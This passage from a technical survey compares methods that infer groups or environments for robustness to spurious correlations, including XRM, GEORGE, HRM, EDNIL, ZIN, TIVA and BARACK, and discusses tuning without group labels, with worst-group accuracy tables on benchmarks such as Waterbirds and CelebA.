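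On Waterbirds, the count closely tracked the final model's worst-group accuracy. The combination of settings chosen using the count led to 87.3%, and quite different settings did nearly as well. However, the count measures only how biased the twins are, not whether the feature they rely on is spurious.

XRM also takes little compute. For images, the twins are simple classifiers on top of a pretrained ResNet-50 with fixed features, and a run on Waterbirds takes 10 minutes. Learning to split, a 2022 method by Bao and Barzilay that searches for the split on which a model generalizes worst, took 20 hours on the same kind of GPU. Its worst-group accuracy also varied by as much as 7 points when Pezeshki and colleagues changed two of its settings. Fixed features may be a disadvantage for XRM, though, because the twins can pick up only shortcuts that are already easy to read from the pretrained network,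 while the second-stage model might learn others.

### Human groups against inferred groups

Pezeshki and colleagues trained GroupDRO with three kinds of groups on seven datasets, including two further image datasets, MetaShift and ImageNetBG. They used the same kind of groups for training and choosing settings, but always measured worst-group accuracy on the human groups. The figures are averages over ten runs.

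| Dataset | Class labels only | Human groups | XRM groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 73.4% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| CMNIST | 9.9% | 10.1% | 69.7% |
| MetaShift | 72.5% | 80.3% | 77.5% |
| ImageNetBG | 78.3% | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Average | 61.6% | 70.1% | 78.1% |

On Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, GroupDRO averages 80.4% with XRM's groups and 80.6% with human-annotated ones. This is a strong result for XRM, which uses no group labels before the final test.

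XRM's 8-point average lead across all seven datasets comes entirely from CMNIST. Without it, human groups are ahead by about half a point (80.1% against 79.5%). In both of CMNIST's human environments, a colour rule is more accurate than a shape rule, so GroupDRO does not push the model away from using colour. XRM instead put digits with the usual colour in one environment and digits with the unusual colour in the other, where the colour rule always fails.

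The result also depends on the method used in the second stage. Pezeshki and colleagues tried two simpler methods, giving every group equal weight and cutting every group down to the size of the smallest. Over the six datasets other than CMNIST, human groups beat XRM's by 1.9 points with equal weights and by more than 3 points with equal sizes. The largest gap is on CivilComments, where cutting groups to equal size gives 71.1% with human groups and 44.6% with XRM's, probably because a very small inferred group leaves little data to train on.

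Two of the datasets are weak tests of the groups. On ImageNetBG, all three kinds of groups give the same accuracy. On MultiNLI, ERM reaches 72.0% when its settings are chosen with human validation groups, about the same as GroupDRO with XRM's groups.

XRM always makes two environments, even for the DomainBed image datasets, which come from four or six sources. Researchers can also use it to look for shortcuts in data that nobody has divided into environments. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it separated planes against blue sky and deer on green land from less typical pictures of each. The evidence is a sample of images, with no measured gain in accuracy.

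### When the easy feature is the right one

XRM cannot determine from pooled data which feature is invariant, so it must fail on some datasets. Pezeshki and colleagues test this on four versions of coloured digits, which vary whether shape or colour is invariant and which of the two better predicts the label in the pooled data. In each test set, the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time. The table shows average test accuracy.

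| Version | Invariant feature | Shape agrees, pooled | Colour agrees, pooled | ERM | XRM with GroupDRO | Invariant feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | Shape | 75% | 85% | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| InverseCMNIST | Shape | 85% | 75% | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| InverseMCOLOR | Colour | 85% | 75% | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| MCOLOR | Colour | 75% | 85% | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.85 |

XRM helps when shape is the right feature and hurts when colour is, whichever is the stronger predictor, because a network learns colour faster. On both versions where colour is the right feature, ERM already matches a model that uses only the invariant feature, so it is best to leave the data unsplit. CMNIST and MCOLOR have the same pooled distribution, and so do the two inverse versions, so nobody can tell from the training data whether to use XRM or ERM, as Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge.

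The harm is probably larger than these figures suggest. Let $q$ be the share of images on which a model follows the shape when shape and colour point to different labels. If it follows both when they agree, its test accuracy is

$$\text{CMNIST: } 0.10 + 0.65\,q \qquad\qquad \text{MCOLOR: } 0.85 - 0.75\,q$$

An accuracy of 0.71 on CMNIST means $q$ is about 0.94, and the same model would score about 0.15 on MCOLOR, far below the reported 0.57. The formula fits the EIIL results of Lin and colleagues well. From 67.2% on CMNIST it predicts 19% on MCOLOR, and they measured 17.8%. The XRM runs on the two versions must therefore have differed in more than the test set, perhaps in the settings or the training time. With the same training on the same pooled data, XRM would score about as low on MCOLOR as EIIL.

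Mislabelled examples cause a similar problem. CrossSplit (Kim et al., 2023) also trains two networks on separate parts of the data, but it treats their confident errors on each other's part as a sign of wrong labels, while XRM treats them as a sign of minority examples. If labels in Waterbirds were flipped at random, twins that follow the background would therefore mark the same examples as JTT's reference model does. Most of these would be mislabelled, and GroupDRO would give them extra weight. A training loss that tolerates wrong labels does not solve this, because the wrong labels enter when the method builds the error set. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* makes this point about error sets in general.

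### Later methods

Memorization-aware training (MAT), by Bayat and colleagues, keeps XRM's twins but does without groups. It adds a correction to the model's output $f(x)$ during training:

$$\text{loss} = \ell\left(\text{softmax}\left(f(x) + \log \bar p(\cdot \mid x)\right),\, y\right)$$

Here $\bar p(y \mid x)$ estimates how often each label occurs among examples with the same held-out prediction. Suppose the twins are fully confident and predict from the background alone in Waterbirds. Of the 3,554 birds on land, 56 are waterbirds, so the correction is $\log(56/3554) = -4.15$ for "waterbird" and $-0.02$ for "landbird". A new model that gives both labels equal logits has a loss of 4.15 on a waterbird on land and 0.02 on a landbird on land. The correction already accounts for everything the background predicts about the label, so the model can reduce its loss only by learning about the bird.

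Without group labels, MAT reaches the following worst-group accuracies. The XRM figures come from the original paper, not from a new run.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRM with GroupDRO | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% | 80.4% |
| MAT | 88.1% | 89.9% | 73.0% | 68.1% | 79.8% |

MAT is therefore a simpler second stage, but no more accurate. Bayat and colleagues also argue that it requires less care in choosing when to stop training. In a small logistic regression, upweighting some examples changed the path of training but not the final classifier, whereas shifting the outputs changed both. But the shift in that demonstration grows with the model's weights, while MAT's is fixed in advance, so the result supports their argument only indirectly.

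Two other methods replace the twins with a single model. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) holds out part of the data and, from each class in that part, takes equal numbers of the highest-loss and lowest-loss examples. The high-loss examples stand in for the minority. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* holds out no data. It blurs the images and flags those whose predictions change, on the theory that predictions for memorized examples are more fragile. On Waterbirds, the blur changed the prediction for about 70% of each minority group, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. The common groups are so much larger that only 169 of the 462 flagged images were minority examples. Training on the true groups instead of the flagged ones raised worst-group accuracy by 5 points.

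Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, make the first model worse by a different route. After every epoch, they reset each example's weight to

$$\lambda_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\ell_i}{\text{median}_j\, \ell_j}\right)$$

An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with five times that loss gets 0.007, so examples that do not fit the shortcut soon have almost no effect on the first model. A second model then learns what the first one missed, and the losses of both models determine which 10% of the training data to keep. Ordinary training on that 10% gave 91.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without group labels, compared with 81.2% for class-balanced ERM on all the data.

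However, Waterbirds is an easy test for such methods. Fazla and Hashemi reached 88.1% on it just by keeping the 10% of images that scored highest on a standard measure of error. On MetaShift, the same rule reached 35.2%, while their own method reached 79.4%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, criticize separate reference models in general, because a split made by one network reflects the features that network learned, and the network later trained on the split may learn different ones. ProME instead splits the data in half by how clearly the model in training separates each example from the other class. On Waterbirds, this gave 78.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 69.0% when the same rule used a fixed reference model. That reference model was not a pair of XRM twins, so the result does not show how much XRM would gain from the same change.

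The difference disappeared when Wang and colleagues refitted the last layer on validation data with human group labels: the scores were 90.3% and 90.6%. With this refitting, ProME averages 87.0% across Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. They list 83.1% for XRM with GroupDRO, again copied from the original paper, and 83.9% for the best earlier method that fits a classifier to group-labelled validation data.

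## Splitting by feature clusters or by recorded side information

JTT, EIIL and XRM all split the data using a model's mistakes, so they depend on the model making the right ones. Other methods cluster the data, split on a variable recorded with each example, or predict the missing group labels from a few known ones.

### Clustering the features of an ERM model

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, start from the observation that a network trained only to separate classes often also separates different kinds of example within a class. Their method, GEORGE, has three steps.

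1. Train a model with ERM and take the output of its second-to-last layer as the features of each example.
2. Reduce the features to a few dimensions and cluster them separately within each class.
3. Train a new model with GroupDRO, using the clusters as groups.

GEORGE chooses the number of clusters automatically, using a score that compares each example's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. Standard methods such as k-means often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and the small clusters are often the rare groups. GEORGE therefore also divides the data more finely and keeps the small clusters that pass a filter.

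We can expect some separation because a model's prediction depends only on its features. If two groups in a class had the same feature distribution, the model would be equally accurate on both. A large gap in accuracy therefore means that the distributions differ a lot, though they may not form distinct clusters. The theory behind GEORGE makes the stronger assumption that each group follows its own Gaussian distribution in a known feature space. Under that assumption, the excess worst-group loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ training examples, the same rate as with true group labels.

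GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. GroupDRO with the true groups reached 89.3% on CelebA. The table shows why the clusters did worse than the true groups. For each rare group, it describes the best-matching cluster. The last two columns are minimum values over repeated runs.

| Dataset and features | Rare group | Share of its class | Share of the cluster | Part of the group in the cluster |
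|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds on land | 5% | 19% | 91% |
| Waterbirds, ERM | Landbirds on water | 5% | 33% | 93% |
| CelebA, ERM | Blond men | 6% | 14% | 88% |
| CelebA, BiT | Blond men | 6% | 93% | 68% |

The cluster for waterbirds on land contains about 51 of the 56 training images of that group, along with roughly 200 waterbirds on water. On CelebA, blond men make up only 14% of their cluster, so GroupDRO mostly protects blond women there.

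BiT is an image network pretrained on a very large photo collection. Clustering BiT features rather than ERM features raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 87.3%, close to what GroupDRO achieves with the true groups. ERM features worked better on the other datasets. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues leave automatic selection between the two to future work, so for now the choice requires knowing which groups matter.

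GEORGE also clusters the validation data and keeps the version of the model with the highest accuracy on its worst validation cluster. By default, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues weight the Waterbirds validation images to reproduce the skew of the training data. Without this weighting, worst-group accuracy rose from 76.2% to 83.3%, but that gain depended on a validation set that people had balanced by background.

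Clustering can reveal a problem that training on the clusters does not fix. ISIC is a collection of skin-lesion photographs labelled benign or malignant, and 48% of the benign ones contain a coloured patch that makes them easy to classify. An ERM model had an AUC of 0.957 overall, but 0.922 without the patch images and 0.875 on the lesions that needed a biopsy to diagnose. GEORGE was not given biopsy labels, but in 70% of runs it found a cluster in which at least 77% of the images had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in the other clusters. Its AUC on these lesions was only 0.876. GroupDRO with true groups did no better, so the clusters were probably not the reason GEORGE failed to improve on ERM there.

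Another way to avoid using errors is to split by the reference model's predictions. Chen, Xiong and colleagues' method, SCILL, groups examples with similar predictions, so that within a group the prediction carries no further information about the label. It then weights the examples to balance the labels in each group. In Waterbirds, a reference model that used only the background would put 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds in its "land" group, and each of those waterbirds would get about 62 times the weight of a landbird. SCILL still needs a reference model that has learned the spurious feature.

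### Clustering by how features relate to the label

GEORGE groups examples that look alike, while HRM, introduced in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021), groups examples whose features predict the label in the same way.

They illustrate the need for such groups with photographs of cats and dogs. In one environment, 90% of cats are in water and 90% of dogs are on grass. Irma signs 90% of the cat photographs and Eric signs 90% of the dog photographs. In the other environment, the background percentages are the same but the signatures are swapped. Comparing the environments rules out the signature as a stable predictor of the label, but not the background, which predicts the label equally well in both, so correct environment labels can still be too coarse. Splitting each environment into the 90% of photographs with the usual background for their animal and the 10%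 without it rules out the background too.

HRM alternates between two modules. One clusters the data by fitting several prediction rules at once:

$$\min_{\Theta, q} \; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} q_j\, h_j(\psi_i, y_i), \qquad h_j(\psi, y) = \mathcal{N}\left(y;\; f_{\Theta_j}(\psi),\, \sigma^2\right)$$

Here $\psi_i$ contains the features of example $i$ that HRM currently treats as spurious, $f_{\Theta_j}$ is the rule of cluster $j$, and $q_j$ is the cluster's share of the data. The term $h_j$ is a normal density centred on the rule's prediction, so it is larger when the prediction is closer to the label. Each example most likely goes to a cluster whose rule predicts its label well. The other module trains a model on these clusters, gives each input feature a weight between 0 and 1, and penalizes features whose relation to the label differs between clusters. The first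 round of clustering uses all features as $\psi$, and each later round uses the features this module left out.

HRM assumes that the relation between spurious features and the label can change arbitrarily between environments. It also assumes that invariant features help more when a predictor moves from one environment to another than they do within a single environment, and that every input column is either invariant or spurious. This last assumption can be reasonable for a table of medical or financial records, but not for the pixels of an image.

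Liu, Hu and colleagues tested HRM on simulated data in which 95% of the 2,000 training examples had a strong spurious correlation and the other 5% had the opposite one. The table shows the prediction error over ten test environments.

| Method | Mean error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.510 | 0.608 |
| EIIL | 0.507 | 0.613 |
| HRM, one round | 0.488 | 0.577 |
| IRM, true environments | 0.456 | 0.472 |
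| HRM | 0.449 | 0.465 |

In another simulation, the spurious features were effects of the label. HRM's error stayed between 0.314 and 0.322 in all ten environments, while ERM's rose from 0.290 to 0.689. When HRM ran for only one round, its error was 1.060 to 1.430, much worse than ERM's, so the repetition is essential. However, HRM scored about 50%, no better than guessing, in all six versions of a classification simulation by Lin and colleagues.

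*Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) removes the restriction to raw columns. Its method, KerHRM, describes each example by how a neural network's output responds to small changes in the network's weights, and looks for an invariant direction among these responses. KerHRM takes a lot of compute. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2023) ran it on only 5,000 of the 50,000 CMNIST training images, and its accuracy on the hardest test set had a standard deviation of 11.5 points between runs.

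Their own method, EDNIL, replaces the clusters with a network that has one shared encoder $\Psi$ and a separate output head $f^e$ for each environment. An example goes to the environment whose head predicts its label best:

$$P(e \mid x, y) = \frac{\exp\left(-\ell(f^e(\Psi(x)), y)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{e'} \exp\left(-\ell(f^{e'}(\Psi(x)), y)/\tau\right)}$$

The setting $\tau$ controls how sharp the assignment is. With $\tau = 1$, an example with losses of 0.1 and 2.3 under two heads belongs to the first environment with probability 0.90. EDNIL alternates between training this network with three losses and running IRM training on the resulting split.

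- The diversification loss pushes the heads apart, so that each example fits one head well and the others badly.
- The label independence loss keeps the mix of labels the same in every environment.
- The invariance loss keeps the current IRM model's average loss similar across environments, so that the split does not follow features that the IRM model already treats as invariant.

EDNIL assumes a causal graph in which the environment is independent of the label and changes only how the spurious features relate to the label. Its label independence loss enforces that independence, which prevents the useless split by label that EIIL's binned shortcut can produce. When Huang, Liao and colleagues removed this loss, accuracy on Adult-Confounded fell from 77.5% to 41.3%, about the same as ERM.

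The table shows accuracy on the hardest test set or group for each dataset. SNLI, like MultiNLI, is a collection of sentence pairs, and its hard cases are the ones that a model seeing only the second sentence confidently gets wrong. IRM used ideal environments, which separate examples by whether the spurious feature agrees with the label.

| Dataset | ERM | EIIL | EDNIL | IRM, ideal environments |
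|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult-Confounded | 40.7% | 70.2% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| CMNIST, 20% label noise | 21.7% | 63.1% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| Waterbirds | 72.8% | 68.6% | 78.6% | 83.2% |
| SNLI | 52.6% | 51.7% | 54.5% | 56.9% |

EDNIL comes close to IRM on the first two datasets, which have artificial spurious correlations. On SNLI, where the bias arose naturally, EDNIL gains only 1.9 points, but the ideal environments add only 4.3. Huang, Liao and colleagues used no group labels for tuning, since they chose the settings on validation data with the same skew as the training data.

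EDNIL is less sensitive to its starting point than EIIL, but it cannot identify the spurious feature from the data alone. In CMNIST, one head could predict the label that the colour indicates and the other head the opposite label, or the heads could do the same with shape. Both splits fit every example perfectly and have balanced labels, so the first two losses do not favour either. Pretraining the encoder and one head with ERM probably steers EDNIL towards colour.

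### ZIN: splitting on a recorded variable

Lin and colleagues proved that pooled data do not determine the invariant features, so their method, ZIN, uses an additional variable $Z$ recorded with each example, such as the time, the place or a piece of metadata. A small network $\rho$ takes only $z$ as input and divides each example among $K$ environments, with shares that add up to 1. The loss in environment $k$ is

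$$R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega, \Phi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho^{(k)}(z_i)\, \ell\left(f_\omega(\Phi(x_i)), y_i\right)$$

where $\Phi$ computes the features and $f_\omega$ is the classifier on top. The full objective is

$$\min_{\omega, \Phi} \; \max_{\rho,\, \omega_1, \dots, \omega_K} \; R(\omega, \Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega, \Phi) - R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega_k, \Phi) \right]$$

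The term in brackets is how much a classifier $\omega_k$ fitted to environment $k$ would reduce the loss compared with the shared classifier $\omega$. If the features are invariant, the reduction is zero. The maximization searches for the split with the largest reductions, so the model is penalized for relying on a spurious feature.

This objective is hard to optimize, so Lin and colleagues replace the savings with squared gradients, as in IRMv1. They first train a model with ERM while adjusting $\rho$ to maximize the penalty, then fix $\rho$ and train the model with the penalty. This is fairly close to EIIL, which also searches for the split on which a biased model most violates invariance. The main difference is that ZIN's split can depend only on $z$.

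ZIN needs two conditions. Let $H(Y \mid X)$ be the lowest possible loss when predicting $Y$ from $X$, which for cross-entropy is the conditional entropy. As before, $X_v$ denotes the invariant features. The first condition is that the recorded variable adds nothing about the label once the invariant features are known:

$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every } \rho$$

The second is that for each spurious feature $X_s^k$, some split changes its relation to the label:

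$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0 \quad \text{for some } \rho$$

CMNIST satisfies both if $Z$ records which training environment an image came from. Colour leaves 0.610 bits of uncertainty about the label in the pooled data, and 0.595 bits when the environment is also known. Shape leaves 0.811 bits in both cases.

Lin and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, these conditions are sufficient for ZIN to select exactly the invariant features from a list. They also prove that both conditions are necessary. If the first fails, leaving out an invariant feature gives a better value of the objective, and if the second fails, including a spurious feature does. They extend the positive result to linear mixtures of features, but have no guarantee for general neural networks.

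To meet the first condition, $Z$ must not be a direct cause or effect of the label. It may influence the label only through the invariant features, as when the time of day affects what a photograph shows. We cannot confirm this from data because the invariant features are unknown. People still have to understand how $Z$ relates to the label, though they no longer have to label each example's environment.

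### Why the input and label cannot serve as the recorded variable

Lin and colleagues show that letting the split depend on the training inputs and labels violates the first condition. If $Z$ contains the label, a split can reveal it, so $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z))$ can fall to zero even though the invariant features alone leave some uncertainty about the label. They count EIIL, which assigns each example to an environment separately, as a case of this.

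The result removes the guarantee, but EIIL may still work. In CMNIST, a split by whether colour agrees with the label leaves shape invariant, since shape still leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the label. A split by whether shape agrees with the label makes shape look spurious, since shape and environment together then determine the label. The first condition must hold for every possible split, so the second split violates it. EIIL uses only one split, and a reference model that relies on colour should lead it to the harmless colour-based split. The same reasoning applies to HRM and EDNIL, whose environments also depend on the label.

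The proof also requires the invariant features to leave some uncertainty about the label. In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label, apart from any labelling errors, so no split can add information about the label and the first condition holds automatically.

Lin and colleagues tested different choices of $Z$ in a simulation where the spurious correlation varies along one of two map coordinates. The table shows ZIN's average and worst accuracy over four test environments.

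| What the split can depend on | First condition | Second condition | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | Holds | Holds | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| The coordinate that matters | Holds | Holds | 78.8% | 77.2% |
| The other coordinate | Holds | Fails | 56.3% | 16.8% |
| The input | Fails | Holds | 59.9% | 26.0% |
| The input and the label | Fails | Holds | 71.1% | 58.9% |

ERM, which doesn't split the data, had a worst accuracy of 16.6% in this setting. Splitting by input and label was 18 points worse than splitting by place, but 42 points better than ERM. EIIL did almost the same as splitting by input and label, with a mean accuracy of 71.0% and a worst accuracy of 58.7%.

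### Experiments with time, place and metadata

Lin and colleagues also ran ZIN on the simulation described earlier, where the spurious feature becomes less reliable over time, with time as $Z$. The table shows mean accuracy over four test environments, with the lowest in brackets, for the two of the six settings that differ most.

| Method | Invariant 90% reliable, spurious 99.9% then 70% | Invariant 80% reliable, spurious 99.9% then 90% |
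|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.4% (57.3%) | 52.9% (7.6%) |
| EIIL | 38.4% (16.8%) | 70.1% (59.4%) |
| ZIN | 87.5% (85.4%) | 73.6% (64.7%) |
| IRM, true environments | 87.6% (85.5%) | 73.8% (65.3%) |

ZIN nearly matched IRM in both settings. In a version with four places, two pairs of which had identical spurious correlations, ZIN merged the duplicates and beat IRM trained on the true environments (88.7% against 83.7%).

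The real datasets are a harder test because nobody knows whether the conditions hold. The next table also includes two versions of TIVA, Tan and colleagues' method, which looks for a suitable splitting variable in the input. The house price figures are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Method | House prices, mean error | CelebA, worst accuracy | Land cover, accuracy in Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
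| ERM | 0.476 | 47.6% | 58.3% |
| EIIL | 0.963 | 50.5% | 64.8% |
| IRM, environments made by people | 0.446 | 75.0% | not reported |
| ZIN, best choice of variable | 0.334 | 67.3% | 66.1% |
| TIVA, learned features | 0.305 | 60.3% | 68.3% |
| TIVA, selected features | 0.328 | 45.7% | 68.3% |

**House prices.** The models train on houses built from 1900 to 1950 and predict the prices of houses built later, with prices adjusted for each year's average. ZIN splits by year of construction and reduces ERM's error by 30%. IRM, using five hand-made environments of ten years each, improved on ERM much less. Lin and colleagues also gave EIIL and HRM the year as an ordinary input and concluded that this did not help. HRM's results were mixed, however, as its mean error fell from 0.462 to 0.422 but its worst error rose slightly.

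**CelebA.** The task is to predict whether a person is smiling, in photographs where smiling correlates with gender. ZIN is not given gender, but it can use other annotations, such as "young", "big nose" or "eyeglasses". With one annotation, its worst-case accuracy was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. With four it was 63.5%, and with seven 67.3%. More annotations give the split more ways to expose the correlation with gender. However, ZIN needed seven annotated attributes to come within 8 points of IRM, which needed only one.

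One of the seven, "high cheekbones", is also a doubtful choice because smiling lifts the cheeks. The annotation is therefore probably partly an effect of the label, which the first condition rules out. Accuracy still rose as Lin and colleagues added annotations, so a small violation may do little harm in practice.

The land cover task is to identify the type of land cover from a series of satellite measurements, with training data from outside Africa and test data from Africa. ZIN reached 66.1% when it split by latitude and longitude, and 62.5% with climate variables. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to climate directly carrying information about land cover, which violates the first condition. This can't be the whole explanation, because a place's average climate depends on its location, so in principle location carries nearly all the same information. The small network $\rho$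 may be unable to work out the climate from two coordinates. EIIL, which used neither variable, did better than ZIN with climate.

### TIVA: finding the splitting variable in the input

TIVA uses ZIN's objective, but takes $Z$ from the input itself. It learns a function $u(X)$ that is independent of the label, and splits the data on that:

$$\min_{\omega, \Phi} \; \max_{\rho,\, \omega_1, \dots, \omega_K} \; \mathcal{L} \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(u(X), Y) = 0$$

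Here $\mathcal{L}$ is ZIN's objective with $\rho$ applied to $u(X)$, and $I$ is mutual information, which is zero only if the two variables are independent. TIVA assumes that such a part exists, that every spurious feature's relation to the label varies with it, and that faithfulness holds. Under these assumptions, ZIN's two conditions hold without anyone choosing a variable.

Tan and colleagues find $u(X)$ in two ways. For tables, they train a model to predict the label from as few columns as possible, then split on the columns it leaves out. For images and sequences, they train an encoder whose output must help reconstruct the input but must not let another network predict the label.

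One weakness of the column method is that a model using as few columns as possible also leaves out columns that predict the label but repeat information from others. TIVA could then split on a column that depends on the label. This may help explain why TIVA did slightly worse than ERM on the worst CelebA test set.

TIVA's results are otherwise good for a method that uses no recorded variable. On land cover it beat ZIN, but its ordinary inputs included latitude and longitude, so it may have found the same variable ZIN used. In the first setting of the time simulation, the column version reached a worst accuracy of 79.6%, close to ZIN's 85.4%. In the second, where the spurious correlation varied little over time, it reached only 34.8%, compared with 59.4% for EIIL.

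### Predicting group labels from a few known ones

Sometimes people know which groups matter, but labelling all the training data is too expensive. *BARACK* (Sohoni, Sanjabi et al., 2022) trains a classifier on a few group-labelled examples, uses it to predict the group of every other training example, and then runs GroupDRO on the predicted groups.

The group classifier also receives the class label, which in Waterbirds is the bird type, so there it only has to recognise the background. Leaving out the label lowered the final worst-group accuracy on every dataset, often by 10 points or more.

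The table shows worst-group accuracy when BARACK has 32 labelled examples per group for training and another 32 per group for validation. U-CIFAR10 is a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, from which Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues removed 95% of the airplanes.

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | U-CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 60.6% | 39.7% | 88.4% |
| GEORGE | None | 76.2% | 53.7% | 93.4% |
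| JTT | Validation only | 88.0% | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| EIIL | Validation only | 87.3% | 81.3% | 85.3% |
| BARACK | 32 + 32 per group | 89.6% | 83.8% | 94.5% |
| GroupDRO | All | 90.9% | 89.3% | 97.0% |

BARACK came within 1.3 points of GroupDRO on Waterbirds with 256 labels in total. On CelebA, it used 16 training labels per group and beat all the methods that had no training group labels.

These counts make the task look easier than it is. On Waterbirds, 32 labels per group cover more than half of the 56 waterbirds on land, so BARACK is given the true group of most of the rarest training images. On CelebA, only about one training photograph in 117 shows a blond man. Finding 16 of them would mean checking about 1,900 photographs at random, or about 270 if only those labelled blond were checked. Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues drew their examples from groups that were already marked, so their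 experiments leave out the work of finding them.

The unlabelled examples can reduce the number of labels needed. With 8 labelled examples per group on U-CIFAR10, BARACK reached 90.4%. Also training the group classifier on its own confident predictions for unlabelled images raised this to 94.0%, and raised the classifier's accuracy on its worst group from 42.9% to 83.7%.

*Spread Spurious Attribute* (2022) predicts groups for the unlabelled training data by dividing it into several parts and training a separate group predictor for each. Each predictor learns from the labelled examples and the other parts, so it never trains on the images whose groups it predicts. Each group has its own confidence threshold for accepting predictions, because a single threshold could let the common groups crowd out the rare ones. The final model then trains with GroupDRO on the predicted groups.

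Predicting people's demographic groups can raise privacy concerns, so Lokhande and colleagues (2022) instead minimize an upper bound on the GroupDRO loss. According to Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues, this method beats ERM but has substantially lower worst-group performance than methods that predict the groups, possibly because the bound is loose.

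## Tuning without group labels

JTT, LfF and EIIL train without group labels, but their published results depend on group labels in the validation set. To measure this dependence, Liu and colleagues tuned JTT and two other methods twice, once for worst-group and once for average validation accuracy. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
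|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When tuned for average accuracy, all three methods have lower worst-group accuracy than plain ERM tuned for worst-group accuracy, which reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA.

Tuning for average accuracy gives little weight to small groups. In CelebA, blond men make up 0.9% of the training photographs. In a validation set with the same mix, going from getting all of them wrong to getting all of them right would raise average accuracy by only 0.9 points. The JTT model with the highest worst-group accuracy had an average accuracy 7.6 points below ERM's, so tuning for the average would reject it. Liu and colleagues found that such tuning typically led to a weaker weight penalty and longer training, both of which make it easier for a network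 to memorize the rare examples.

### Results with and without validation labels

Pezeshki and colleagues compare methods with and without human-labelled validation groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments.

| Method | Group-labelled validation data | No group labels |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.3% | 63.9% |
| LfF | 68.9% | 56.9% |
| JTT | 76.2% | 58.9% |
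| AFR | 78.6% | not reported |
| XRM with GroupDRO | not reported | 80.4% |

JTT drops 17 points when tuned without group labels, which puts it 5 points below ERM. EIIL has no CivilComments result in this setting, but its average on the other three datasets falls from 75.5% to 57.0%.

The 17-point difference is not due only to losing the labels. The figures for JTT and LfF without group labels match those in the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, who tried 16 random combinations of settings and chose among them by worst-class accuracy. The figures with labels come from earlier papers that used different code and searches. Pezeshki and colleagues also call JTT the second-best method without group labels, but they list another method, BAM, at 79.8%, 0.6 points behind XRM.

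Bayat and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they ran the same method, MAT, with two kinds of validation groups.

| Validation groups | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 88.1% | 90.5% | 74.6% | 74.0% | 81.8% |
| Inferred by XRM | 88.1% | 89.9% | 73.0% | 68.1% | 79.8% |

MAT loses only 2 points on average, nearly all of it on CivilComments and MultiNLI. It adds just one hyperparameter and does not depend on stopping a reference model at the right moment, which is probably why it loses so much less than JTT.

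### How few labels are enough

Liu and colleagues also tuned JTT for worst-group accuracy on smaller and smaller parts of the validation set.

| Part of the validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

A tenth of the Waterbirds validation set is 119 images, and a twentieth of CelebA's is 993. The drop at a twentieth of Waterbirds is unsurprising, because only about 7 of its 60 images show waterbirds on land, and each mistake on them lowers the group's accuracy by 14 points. A twentieth of CelebA probably contains only about 9 blond men, but tuning still worked, so many settings of JTT must do well there.

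These counts understate the labeling work, at least for Waterbirds. Its validation set is balanced by background, so 119 images include about 14 waterbirds on land. A random sample of 119 images with the training data's mix would include one or two, and finding 14 would mean checking about 1,200 images.

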